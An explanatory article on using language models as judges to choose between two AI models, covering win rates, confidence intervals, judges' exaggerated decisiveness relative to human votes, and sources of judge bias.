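# When an Overconfident AI Judge Helps or Harms the Choice Between Two Models

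## How an AI judge is used to choose between two models

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the answers of other AI models. Developers use judges to check whether a new version of a model improves on the old one, researchers use them to show that a training method works, and companies use them to decide which model to pay for. Asking people instead is slow and expensive. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), after a 2023 study by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons in which neither called a tie. The experts agreed with one another on 81%.

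Many AI judges consistently favour the stronger of two models more heavily than people do. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) found that one judge tended to prefer the stronger model more than 90% of the time in pairs where people preferred it about 80% of the time. Whether this exaggeration does any damage depends on what the person running the comparison wants to learn.

### From one prompt to a decision

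Suppose a company must choose between two models, A and B. It collects 25 prompts of the kind its customers send, and each model answers all of them. For each prompt, the judge sees the prompt and both answers, without the models' names, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Another common method is to have the judge score each answer separately, say from 0 to 100, and the higher score wins. Separate scoring requires fewer judgments when there are many models to compare, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between two answers.

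The order in which an AI judge sees two answers can change its verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order, it returned the same verdict only 65% of the time, and the other judges they tried did worse. Their remedy was to run every comparison in both orders, count a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise call a tie. Evaluators still run both orders with newer judges. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), whose judges include GPT-5.1, compares the results from both orders before assigning a final label of A wins, B wins or tie.

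The verdicts are then combined into a win rate, which Gera and colleagues calculate by dividing a model's wins by the number of prompts that did not end in a tie. In the company's case, the judge returns 17 verdicts for A, 8 for B and no ties, so A's win rate is 17/25, or 68%. Because ties are left out of the denominator, A's win rate can rise without any more wins. If three of B's eight wins had been ties, A's win rate would be 17/22, or 77%.

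The company picks A, because A's win rate is above one half.

### What 25 verdicts can establish

The company does not care about these 25 prompts in particular. It cares about the thousands of requests that customers will send later, and a different 25 would have produced a different count. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by treating the prompts as a random draw from a much larger population of possible prompts. If a win rate *p* comes from *n* independent prompts, its standard error, the typical distance between the observed figure and the long-run one, is

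√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 17 out of 25, the standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32/25), or about 9.3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 68%, from just under 50% to 86%.

The usual 95% interval is slightly too narrow for small evaluations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated many of them with known true scores and found that, at 100 prompts, the interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time. When a model wins 25 out of 25, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean perfect certainty from 25 observations. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval, which behaves better in small samples, or a Bayesian calculation. For 17 wins out of 25, the Wilson interval runs from 48% to 83%. The Bayesian calculation starts by treating every long-run win rate as equally likely. After 17 wins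 and 8 losses, it puts about 96% of the probability on win rates above one half.

That 96% is the probability that this judge would favour A across a long run of similar prompts. It would also be the probability that people favour A only if the judge and people always agreed.

More prompts narrow the interval, but halving the error takes four times as many. A win rate of 68% from 100 prompts has a Wilson interval of 58% to 76%. The interval also assumes that the prompts are independent. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. If the company's 25 prompts came from five customers, they would probably provide less information than 25 prompts from 25 customers.

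### Three meanings of "confidence"

People who call a judge confident, or overconfident, may have any of three quantities in mind.

One measure of the judge's confidence is the probability it attaches to a single verdict. On the seventh prompt, for example, it might pick A with a probability of 95%. The evaluator can ask the judge for this number or read the probability it assigned to the token, or word fragment, that expresses the verdict. A judge is overconfident about single verdicts if its choices are right less often than these probabilities imply, which is how *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the word. The two methods can give very different numbers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), which covers 490 pairs of answers, token probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 and missed the observed frequencies by 0.27 on average, compared with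 0.12 for probabilities the judge gave on request. When token probabilities gave answers about a 3% chance of winning, those answers won 31% of the time.

Confidence can also mean how lopsided the win rate is. A result of 17 to 8 is more lopsided than 13 to 12 but less so than 24 to 1. The judge never reports this number, which comes from counting its verdicts. A judge is overconfident in this sense if its win rates are further from one half than the human win rates for the same pairs of models. "Decisiveness" is a better word for this kind of confidence, which is the main subject of what follows.

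The last is statistical confidence, the 96% worked out above. This is the confidence of the person analysing the results, and it depends on the number of prompts as well as the win rate. If A won 5,200 of 10,000 verdicts, its win rate would be only 52%, but that is four standard errors above one half, so there would be almost no doubt about which model the judge favours. If A won three out of three, its win rate would be 100%, but two evenly matched models would produce that result one time in eight.

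A judge can be overconfident about single verdicts without being decisive. Gera and colleagues asked judges whether an answer was good, yes or no, and used the token probabilities as scores. Those scores tended to be very close to 0 or 1. Yet when the small model Llama-3.1-8B judged this way, its win rates were less lopsided than the human ones.

A judge can also get the win rate wrong when its probabilities on single verdicts are right. Suppose 70% of people prefer A's answer on each of the 25 prompts, and a judge picks A every time with a probability of 70%. Those probabilities are exactly right, since a randomly chosen person would agree with each verdict 70% of the time. But the judge's win rate for A is 100%, while the human win rate is 70%. Adjusting the single-verdict probabilities would not fix this, because they are already correct.

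### The human votes behind the comparison

Showing that a judge's win rates are too lopsided requires human win rates for comparison. Most of these come from public voting sites, the best known of which is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes that the left is better, the right is better, they are tied, or both are bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after the vote and counts only blind votes towards its rankings. Because visitors write their own prompts, each pair of answers normally gets one vote from one person. More specialised arenas also work this way. For example, *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes on complete data analyses, one per comparison.

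A single vote is weak evidence of which answer people prefer on a prompt. If 70% of people would prefer A's answer, a random voter still has a 30% chance of choosing B, and that vote looks the same in the data as one from a prompt where B's answer was plainly better. Votes therefore need to be averaged over many prompts to be informative.

This also limits how often a judge can agree with the votes. A judge that always chose the majority's favourite on such 70–30 prompts would match only 70% of votes. Sun and colleagues report that three current judges matched human votes on 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons, but the judges were not necessarily wrong about the other third. Some of the gap was real disagreement between the judges and people. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. The three judges chose the more correct report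 in 68% to 78% of these cases, while people did so in 40.5%.

People also disagree with each other, so the human win rate depends on who votes. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked graduate students to relabel a random sample of votes, using a search engine to check facts.

| Who compared the answers | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
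| Site visitors | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| First expert | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Second expert | 86.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 78.8% | 79.4% |

The percentages are GPT-4-Turbo's win rates. On both pairs, both experts favoured the stronger model more heavily than the visitors or the AI judge, GPT-4, did. Compared with the visitors, GPT-4 was slightly too decisive on one pair and not decisive enough on the other. These are old models and only two pairs, but they show that whether a judge is more lopsided than people depends on which people it is compared with.

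Voters' standards also drift, but this doesn't seem to change which model they prefer. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tracked 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A win rate that excludes ties and "both are bad" votes is therefore a steadier measure than people's judgments of whether an answer is good.

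### Putting many models on one scale

Arenas compare dozens of models, and some pairs rarely meet. To combine all the results they use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single number for its strength, ξ. The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B)).

The difference is the logarithm of the odds. The company's 17 wins to 8 give odds of 2.125 to 1, or a difference of 0.75. Because differences add, odds multiply. If A beats C at 3 to 1 and C beats B at 2 to 1, the predicted odds that A beats B are 6 to 1, even if A and B were never compared directly. This prediction assumes that preferences combine in this way, which real preferences may not do exactly.

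Leaderboards usually scale their ratings so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points at the top of the leaderboard that Sun and colleagues fitted to their human votes. That lead means odds of about 2.15 to 1, or a win rate of 68%, which is almost exactly the company's result. Their 95% interval for the lead corresponds to win rates of roughly 60% to 76%. The interval from the company's 25 verdicts is about twice as wide and includes 50%.

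### Two questions that one win rate might answer

The company might want to know what share of people prefer A, or only which model more people prefer. If A costs twice as much as B, the share matters, because a 68% preference may justify the price where a 55% preference would not. If the two cost the same and the company has to pick one, it needs only the direction, meaning which model's win rate is above one half.

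In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for single prompts. They define the target as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to the other, and point out that a judge that returns one verdict per prompt discards this probability and typically gives only the majority's choice. The average of this probability over prompts is the human win rate. The company's 68% can differ from the human win rate for two reasons. The 25 prompts may be unrepresentative, an error that shrinks as more prompts are added. The judge's long-run win rate may also differ from the human one, and adding prompts does not reduce that error.

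Any gap between the judge's long-run win rate and the share of the time people prefer A is an error for someone who wants to know that share. If people prefer A 60% of the time and the judge's long-run rate is 68%, a larger sample won't remove the eight-point error. The error does no harm if the aim is only to find out which model people prefer, since both rates are above one half. It may even help, because a sample of 25 prompts is less likely to put B ahead by chance when the long-run rate is 68% than when it is 60%. This benefit depends on the judge exaggerating in the right direction. Judge bias, a systematic lean towards B in particular, could put the judge's win rate on the wrong side of one half, and a larger sample would then make the company more certain of the wrong choice.

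Forecasters face a similar tension between calibration (whether stated probabilities match actual frequencies) and resolution (how well forecasts separate cases that turn out differently). For AI judges, it is unclear how often the improvement in picking the right model outweighs the less accurate estimate of how much people prefer it. This is least clear when the models are close, since a company might see a win rate of 62% when the human win rate is 55%, and mistake a narrow lead for a comfortable one.

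## How a judge's decisiveness is measured

A judge's decisiveness cannot be measured from one pair of candidate models. If people prefer A 80% of the time and the judge's win rate for A is 93%, the judge may exaggerate every gap between models, or it may just favour A. Distinguishing these explanations requires many pairs, each with a win rate from people and one from the judge. Gera and colleagues at IBM Research assembled 968 such pairs and summarised each judge's decisiveness in a single number, α.

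### Two sets of win rates

For the judges' win rates, they took answers from 63 candidate models to the same 500 difficult prompts, a public set called Arena Hard. Each of 48 judge set-ups then scored all of the roughly 32,000 answers. Eight set-ups were reward models, which developers train to output a quality score instead of text. The other 40 came from asking ten general-purpose language models to judge in four formats:

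- a numeric rating from 0 to 100
- a verbal rating from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", with five labels
- a yes-or-no question about whether the answer is good, with the token probability of "yes" as the score
- a comparison with an answer from one fixed reference model, GPT-4-0314, on a five-step scale.

Every format ends in one score per answer, even the last, and the win rates again leave out ties.

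The human win rates came from Chatbot Arena votes on difficult English prompts. Chatbot Arena had included 59 of the 63 models, and visitors had cast about 113,000 votes that picked a winner between two of those 59. Gera and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten such votes. The average pair had about 117 votes, and with that many, a human win rate of 80% has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. With ten votes, the standard error is 13 points.

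The Arena file listed votes but not prompts or answers, so the judges and the human voters were not comparing the same texts. Arena Hard's prompts were chosen to resemble those behind the votes, and Gera and colleagues assume they are similar enough. If the 500 prompts separate strong models from weak ones better than visitors' prompts do, every judge will look more decisive than it is. This problem affects comparisons between judges less, because all 48 set-ups scored the same answers.

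### From win rates to α

Picture each pair as a point on a graph, with the human win rate on the horizontal axis and the judge's on the vertical. If a judge matched people, its points would scatter around the diagonal. For many judges they form an S instead, below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right. Gera and colleagues fit this shape with the cumulative distribution function of the Beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1. It normally has two shape parameters, and they set both equal to α. For a human win rate *h*, the predicted judge win rate is

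F(*h*; α) = ∫₀^*h* *t*^(α−1) (1 − *t*)^(α−1) d*t* ÷ ∫₀^1 *t*^(α−1) (1 − *t*)^(α−1) d*t*.

When α is 1, the formula returns *h* unchanged. Win rates move away from one half when α is above 1 and towards it when α is below 1. At α = 2 the formula simplifies to 3*h*² − 2*h*³, so a human win rate of 0.80 becomes 3 × 0.64 − 2 × 0.512 = 0.896. At α = 3 it is 10*h*³ − 15*h*⁴ + 6*h*⁵, and 0.80 becomes 0.942. The outer columns of the table below use the lowest and highest α in the study.

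| Human win rate | α = 0.598 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 5.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53.6% | 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| 60% | 57.2% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| 80% | 72.8% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

When α is a whole number, the formula gives the probability that A wins a majority among 2α − 1 randomly chosen voters, each of whom prefers A with probability *h*. A judge with α = 2 has the same win rates as a majority vote among three voters, and a judge with α = 3 has those of a vote among five. This comparison illustrates the size of the distortion, but it doesn't mean that judges work like panels of voters.

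The curve passes through 50% for every value of α, so decisiveness alone never makes the judge pick the losing model. Pairs where the judge picks the wrong model appear as scatter around the curve.

A numerical search finds the α that minimises the total absolute distance between the curve and the judge's win rates, weighting each pair in proportion to how far the judge's win rate lies from one half. A pair the judge splits 95–5 therefore has more than twenty times the weight of one split 52–48. This means α mostly describes lopsided pairs and is less trustworthy on close calls.

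Two other features of the fit probably bias α in opposite directions. Human win rates based on few votes are often extreme by chance, which makes a judge look less decisive. The fit also gives more weight to pairs on which the judge's own win rate happened to be extreme, which makes the judge look more decisive. The published table gives no margin of error for α, so small differences between judges may be due to chance.

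### How much judges differ

Of the 48 set-ups, 42 had an α above 1. The median was 2.14, so a typical set-up turned a human win rate of 80% into about 90%. The least decisive set-up was Llama-3.1-8B answering yes or no, with an α of 0.598, and the most decisive was GPT-4o giving verbal ratings, with an α of 5.49.

Much of the variation came from the answer format:

| Format | Mean α | Lowest | Highest |
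|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal rating | 3.62 | 0.84 | 5.49 |
| Numeric rating | 2.50 | 1.20 | 4.33 |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 2.12 | 0.87 | 3.58 |
| Reward model | 2.07 | 1.39 | 2.49 |
| Yes/no token probability | 1.50 | 0.60 | 2.69 |

Verbal ratings were the most decisive format for eight of the ten language models. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, whose verbal ratings had an α below 1. Yes/no probabilities were the flattest format for seven of the ten. For GPT-4o, switching from numbers to words raised α from 2.15 to 5.49. Decisiveness therefore depends on the whole set-up, including the prompt, so an evaluator can't take a value measured for GPT-4o with one prompt and apply it to another.

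Some of the effect may come from ties. With only five labels, two answers often get the same rating, and excluding those prompts can itself make a win rate more lopsided. Reward models produce no ties, but numeric ratings produce many because judges reuse the same few scores.

### Telling decisiveness from judge bias

Gera and colleagues define a judge's bias towards a candidate model as the model's win rate according to the judge minus its win rate according to humans, averaged over all its opponents. By this definition, any decisive judge is biased towards strong models and against weak ones. They therefore also calculate a corrected bias, which replaces the human win rate with the value that the judge's own curve predicts.

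Suppose people prefer model A to each of its opponents 80% of the time, and a judge with α = 2 gives it an average win rate of 95%. The uncorrected bias is 15 points. The curve predicts 89.6%, which leaves 5.4 points as the judge's preference for A in particular.

δ is the standard deviation of a judge's corrected biases across all the candidate models. It ranged from 0.061 to 0.140, or roughly 6 to 14 percentage points. Judges shared several biases. Most judges favoured Athene-70B so heavily that it often came first in their rankings. They also marked down GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Judges favoured their own models less consistently. Llama-3-70B overrated itself by 14 points when using numeric ratings, but showed no such preference with yes/no probabilities.

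### Whether decisive judges rank models better

Gera and colleagues compare each set-up's ranking with the human one using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across the set-ups, τ ranged from 0.369 to 0.819.

More decisive set-ups tended to rank better, with a correlation of 0.55 between decisiveness (α) and ranking quality (τ). Set-ups with more judge bias (δ) tended to rank worse, with a correlation of −0.56 between δ and τ. Decisiveness and bias were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), partly because the bias figure is corrected to remove the effect of decisiveness.

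There are clear exceptions. Llama-3.1-70B with verbal ratings had a high α of 3.90 but a τ of only 0.722. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B had an α of only 1.84 but the best τ in the table, 0.819, which means URM put about 91% of pairs in the human order, compared with 86% for Llama. Llama also had a higher δ (0.120 against 0.085), which fits the idea that judge bias hurt its ranking. GPT-4o with verbal ratings, the most decisive set-up, came 17th.

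The correlation is across set-ups, so it doesn't show that making a given judge more decisive would improve its ranking. Capable language models may be both more decisive and better at judging. The 48 set-ups also aren't independent, since 40 of them share ten language models.

A better test, using the same table, is to compare the verbal and numeric ratings of the same language model. The more decisive format had the higher τ for only three of the ten models, and for two of those the advantage was 0.003 or less. GPT-4o's α more than doubled between the two formats, while its τ went from 0.774 to 0.773. Llama-3.1-70B's α rose from 2.69 to 3.90, and its τ fell from 0.798 to 0.722. The evidence is thin, with ten models and one change of format, but it gives no reason to choose a format for its decisiveness.

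Gera and colleagues also checked two simpler measures of how well a judge's win rates match the human ones. The first is the share of the 968 pairs for which the judge and people put the same model ahead. Its correlation with τ was 0.96, which is unsurprising because τ also counts correctly ordered pairs. The second is the average squared difference between the two win rates, which correlated only weakly with ranking quality (−0.19).

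Squared error tracks ranking quality poorly because it penalises exaggeration that doesn't change the ranking. If people prefer A 80% of the time and the judge's win rate for A is 94.2%, the judge has picked the right model, but its squared error is about 0.020. The squared error is only 0.0016 when the human win rate is 52% and the judge's is 48%, even though the judge has picked the wrong model. Someone who selects a judge by how closely its win rates match human ones could easily reject the judge that ranks the models best.

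### Decisiveness without human votes

α requires human votes on many pairs of models, which most evaluators don't have. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate a similar quantity from several judges' verdicts alone. They take the Bradley–Terry formula and multiply the difference in strength by a factor γ that is specific to each judge:

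P(judge prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−γ(ξ_A − ξ_B)).

A large γ means that the judge reacts strongly to small differences in strength. As γ approaches zero, its verdicts approach coin flips.

γ is an exponent on the odds. If a judge with γ = 1 prefers A at 4 to 1, or 80%, then one with γ = 2 prefers it at 16 to 1, or 94.1%, which is almost the same as the 94.2% for α = 3. A γ of 1.5 gives 88.9%, close to the 89.6% for α = 2. The two scales therefore describe nearly the same distortion, provided that γ = 1 represents human judges.

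Xu and colleagues scale the factors so that their geometric mean across the panel is 1, so γ measures a judge's decisiveness only relative to the other judges. If every judge exaggerated equally, each would have a γ of 1, and the exaggeration would not show. Including human voters as one more member of the panel would allow the judges to be compared with people.

A single factor per judge also cannot represent favouritism towards particular models. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second term for each judge's preferences among models, much as δ complements α. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the judge GLM-4.5-Air scored unusually high on both terms. It followed the panel's consensus strongly but also departed from it strongly on particular models, so a high γ alone would have made it look more reliable than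 it was.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

The judge models in JuStRank date from 2024 or earlier. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tests five newer judges on 4,000 Arena comparisons from 2025, covering nine candidate models. The paper doesn't fit α, but its judges saw the same prompts and answers as the voters, which removes the main weakness of the older data.

Two of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ranked the nine models almost as people did, each with a τ of 0.889. Both also look decisive. Han and Kim report how much more each judge favoured each company's models than the voters did:

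| Judge | Google models | OpenAI models | Anthropic models | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +12.6 points | +9.9 | −10.4 | 0.889 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +15.5 | +12.5 | −11.0 | 0.889 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +8.1 | −1.9 | +10.1 | 0.667 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −11.4 | −7.4 | +24.5 | 0.167 |

In the human ranking, Google and OpenAI models held the first four places and Anthropic models the last three. Haiku and Flash-Lite therefore leaned towards the strong models and away from the weak ones, as decisive judges do. Han and Kim didn't correct their figures for decisiveness, so part of Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google, its own maker, may be ordinary exaggeration. Decisiveness can't explain Luna's results, because it favoured the models that people liked least. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have contributed to this.

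Haiku and Flash-Lite also needed few verdicts to identify the model people preferred. On 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, a sample of 25 verdicts from either judge favored the same model as people did at least 95% of the time. Eight of those pairs needed samples of 50 or more human votes to reach that rate. More lopsided win rates would have this effect, but Han and Kim also count a judge's ties as half a win for each side, which makes the judge's averages steadier.

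An extreme win rate can come entirely from judge bias, even with a newer judge. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers and a group of AI judges compared short stories by models trained to reason and models without that training. Each match-up had 20 pairs of stories. Readers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o 60.0% of the time at one reasoning setting and 62.9% at another, while the judges preferred it 100% of the time at both. Extreme decisiveness would not explain this gap, because even an α of 5.49 would raise 60% to only 74%.

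The third match-up suggests that the judges may instead favour reasoning models in general. Readers chose DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, over DeepSeek-V3 only 42.9% of the time, while the judges chose it 95% of the time. No value of α can move a win rate from one side of 50% to the other. The readers' 95% interval reaches 57.5%, but an α of 5.49 would raise even that to less than 70%. A general preference for reasoning models would explain all three results, and the two GPT-5 match-ups alone could not have distinguished it from decisiveness.

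## Why judges are sharper than people

A judge's win rates might be more lopsided than people's for several reasons. Counting one vote per prompt may hide how consistently most people prefer one model. The judge may favour features that strong models' answers share, whatever the prompt. Or the evaluator may discard the judge's uncertainty when turning its output into verdicts. Gera and colleagues mention differing human preferences and judges' reliance on such features, but could not decide between them. Random judge errors pull win rates towards one half, so a judge is decisive only if another effect outweighs them.

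### The majority view

If 70% of people prefer model A's answer on every prompt, a judge that always picks the more popular answer gives A a win rate of 100% without making a mistake. The human win rate is 70% because it includes the votes of the minority.

Let *p* be the share of people who prefer A's answer on a given prompt. A's human win rate is the average of *p* over all prompts. Its win rate under a judge that reports the majority view is the share of prompts on which *p* is above one half. The judge's win rate is often farther from 50% than the human one, but not always. If 90% of people prefer A on 60 prompts out of 100, and 30% prefer A on the other 40, the human win rate is 66% and the judge's is only 60%. Reporting the majority view sharpens win rates most when people disagree about each prompt but the majority nearly always favours the same model.

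People often disagree about which of two answers is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which three to five people judged each pair of answers. Leaving aside pairs on which everyone's preference was slight, people disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Few of these disagreements looked like carelessness, and more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. The minority votes that a judge leaves out are therefore mostly real preferences, although researchers often call them noise.

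Developers usually merge several people's votes into one majority label, so reward models can learn to predict the majority's choice without accounting for the minority. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on majority labels and another on every individual vote. When people agreed on the better answer, the majority-label model gave its chosen answer an average 79% chance of being preferred, compared with 67% for the other model. The majority-label model was also more confident when most people called a tie, at 66% compared with 58%.

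The majority view also depends on who votes. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the majority among crowd workers with the majority among experts. Where the two disagreed, the judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matched the crowd on 46.3% of items, the experts on 34.0% and neither on the rest. Two other judges also matched the crowd more often than the experts. A judge could therefore report one group's majority view accurately and still look biased when an evaluator compares its answers with another group's votes.

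### Features that strong models share

A judge might instead be following a cue. Suppose A's answers are better organised than B's on 95% of prompts, including many where B's content is better. A judge that decides mainly by organisation will give A a win rate of about 95%. People who weigh organisation against content, or disagree about how much organisation matters, will give A a lower win rate.

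This makes a judge decisive as long as the stronger model usually has the feature, but the same habit becomes judge bias when a weaker model has it. The AI judges that seemed to favour reasoning models' short stories may have been following such a cue.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) provides evidence that each judge applies much the same standards from prompt to prompt. Twenty-one judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. That figure excludes two judges that were very sensitive to answer order. The judges differed more in how much weight they gave each attribute. A weighted sum of a judge's attribute comparisons predicted its overall verdict about 82% of the time, and the weights were nearly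 the same when estimated from either half of the data.

In its win rates, a judge resembles one person with settled tastes more than a crowd. If 70% of people always prefer model A's style and 30% always prefer B's, A's overall human win rate is 70%, but its win rate with each person is either 100% or 0%. A judge that shares the majority's taste will pick A every time, and one that shares the minority's will pick B, the wrong model, every time.

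Some of the disagreement between judges and people seems to come from these weights. Cao and colleagues refitted them to the preference labels in each dataset, without changing the attribute comparisons, and average agreement with the labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. If judges differed from the labels only because individual votes vary at random, refitting the weights would not have helped. But some labels didn't come from people, so the gain is only a rough guide to how far judges' priorities differ from human ones.

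A cue can also make people's choices more lopsided than judges'. In Sun and colleagues' data-analysis comparisons, people had a stronger preference than judges for reports with more figures and pages. But judges chose the report whose AI agent had made more tool calls 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for people, and the gap was similar for the number of files generated. Whether such preferences make a judge's win rates more or less lopsided than people's therefore depends on which features distinguish the two models.

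### Throwing away the judge's doubts

When a language model rates an answer, it assigns a probability to every possible rating. Evaluators usually keep only the most likely rating (the mode), but they could instead take the mean, which weights each rating by its probability. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives an example in which a judge rates two stories from 1 to 5. The mode is 5 for both, which makes a tie, but the means are 3.84 and 3.31, so the first story wins.

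Wang and colleagues compared the mean and the mode using GPT-4o and three smaller judges. The mean picked the better answer more accurately in 92 of 120 cases, each a different combination of judge, prompt format and test. Most of the advantage came from ties. When GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 9 without first writing an explanation, the mode produced ties on 17% of pairs in RewardBench, a test where the better answer in each pair is known. On those tied pairs, the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time.

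Dropping ties can make a judge look more decisive. Using the mean on every pair, GPT-4o picked the better answer 88% of the time. Using the mode and dropping ties would raise this to roughly 91%, because the dropped pairs were the hard ones. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, which tied on 35% of pairs, the figure would rise from 79% to about 85%. A stronger model's win rate would rise in the same way if the prompts where it had little advantage ended in ties and were dropped.

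The mean doesn't restore all of the lost uncertainty, because an evaluator who counts wins still treats 3.84 against 3.31 as a full win. Uncertainty is also lost when a judge compares two answers directly and the evaluator counts only the more likely verdict. Averaging the judge's probabilities over the prompts would preserve this uncertainty, and the average would equal the human win rate if each probability matched the share of people who preferred A.

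A judge's uncertainty predicts human disagreement poorly. Wang and colleagues found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.27 between the spread of GPT-4o's judgments and the spread of people's on answers that several people had compared. When GPT-4o rated separate qualities of an answer, the correlation was 0.36 for correctness and about zero for verbosity. Yet length was the most common reason for disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data. Averaging a judge's probabilities may therefore make its win rates less extreme without making them match people's.

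Asking a judge to reason before it answers narrows the distribution of its verdicts, so the evaluator sees much less of its uncertainty. With ratings rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating distribution on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. When GPT-4o chose directly between two answers, the spread fell from 0.065 to 0.002. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge commits to one line of argument, which leaves little probability for other verdicts.

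Reasoning often made verdicts less accurate as well. When Wang and colleagues had judges give scores and took the mean, the judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning did help the smaller judges when they chose directly between two answers. These results come from 2024 models that wrote one short explanation per verdict, so they may not hold for newer judges trained to reason at length.

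### How random errors flatten win rates

Now suppose that everyone agrees about each prompt, and that people prefer A on a share θ of prompts and B on the rest. The judge picks correctly on a share *q*₁ of the prompts where people prefer A, and on a share *q*₀ of those where they prefer B. A's wins then come from two places: θ*q*₁ from correct verdicts and (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀) from mistakes. Adding them gives

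expected judge win rate = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect, and the algebra is the same for comparing two models. If the true win rate is 80% and the judge is right 75% of the time on both kinds of prompt, the measured win rate is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.25, or 65%. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, it is 74%.

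The multiplier *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 is never above 1, so a judge with the same error rates for every pair of models can shrink the differences between pairs but not widen them. If *q*₀ and *q*₁ are unequal, the judge also favours one side. In Lee and colleagues' example, where *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.7, a true rate of 50% becomes 60%. The judge's figure is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above.

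Judges disagree with individual votes often enough that random errors would severely flatten win rates. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compares GPT-4.1's verdicts with votes from Chatbot Arena. Where the judge and the voter both picked a winner, they agreed in 2,298 of 3,400 cases (67.6%). If every disagreement were a random judge error, a human win rate of 80% would become a judge win rate of about 61%. But the typical set-up in Gera and colleagues' study turned 80% into about 90%. Unless those judges matched votes far better than GPT-4.1 did, many of their disagreements can't have been random errors.

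A judge that predicts the majority's choice can be sharper than people even when it makes errors. If 70% of people prefer A on every prompt, A is the majority's choice on all of them, so θ is 1. A judge that identifies the majority's choice 75% of the time then gives A a win rate of 75%, which is more lopsided than the human 70%. If 80% of people preferred A on every prompt, the same judge would still give A 75%, which is less lopsided than the human 80%.

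A cue can also make the win rate lopsided by causing errors that mostly count against one model. Suppose people prefer A, the stronger model, on 80% of prompts. The judge picks A on 98% of those prompts, but it also picks A on 60% of the prompts where people prefer B. Its win rate for A is then 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 90%. For win rates to be lopsided across many pairs, the judge's errors would have to count mostly against the weaker model in each pair.

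### Why one vote per prompt cannot separate these explanations

Suppose A wins 80 of 100 human votes, one per prompt, and the judge picks A all 100 times. Perhaps 80% of people prefer A on each prompt, and the judge reported the majority view every time. Or perhaps everyone prefers A on 80 prompts and B on the other 20, and the judge got those 20 wrong because it followed a cue. The votes and verdicts look the same in both cases. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that people agree, or that some agreed procedure has settled their disagreements.

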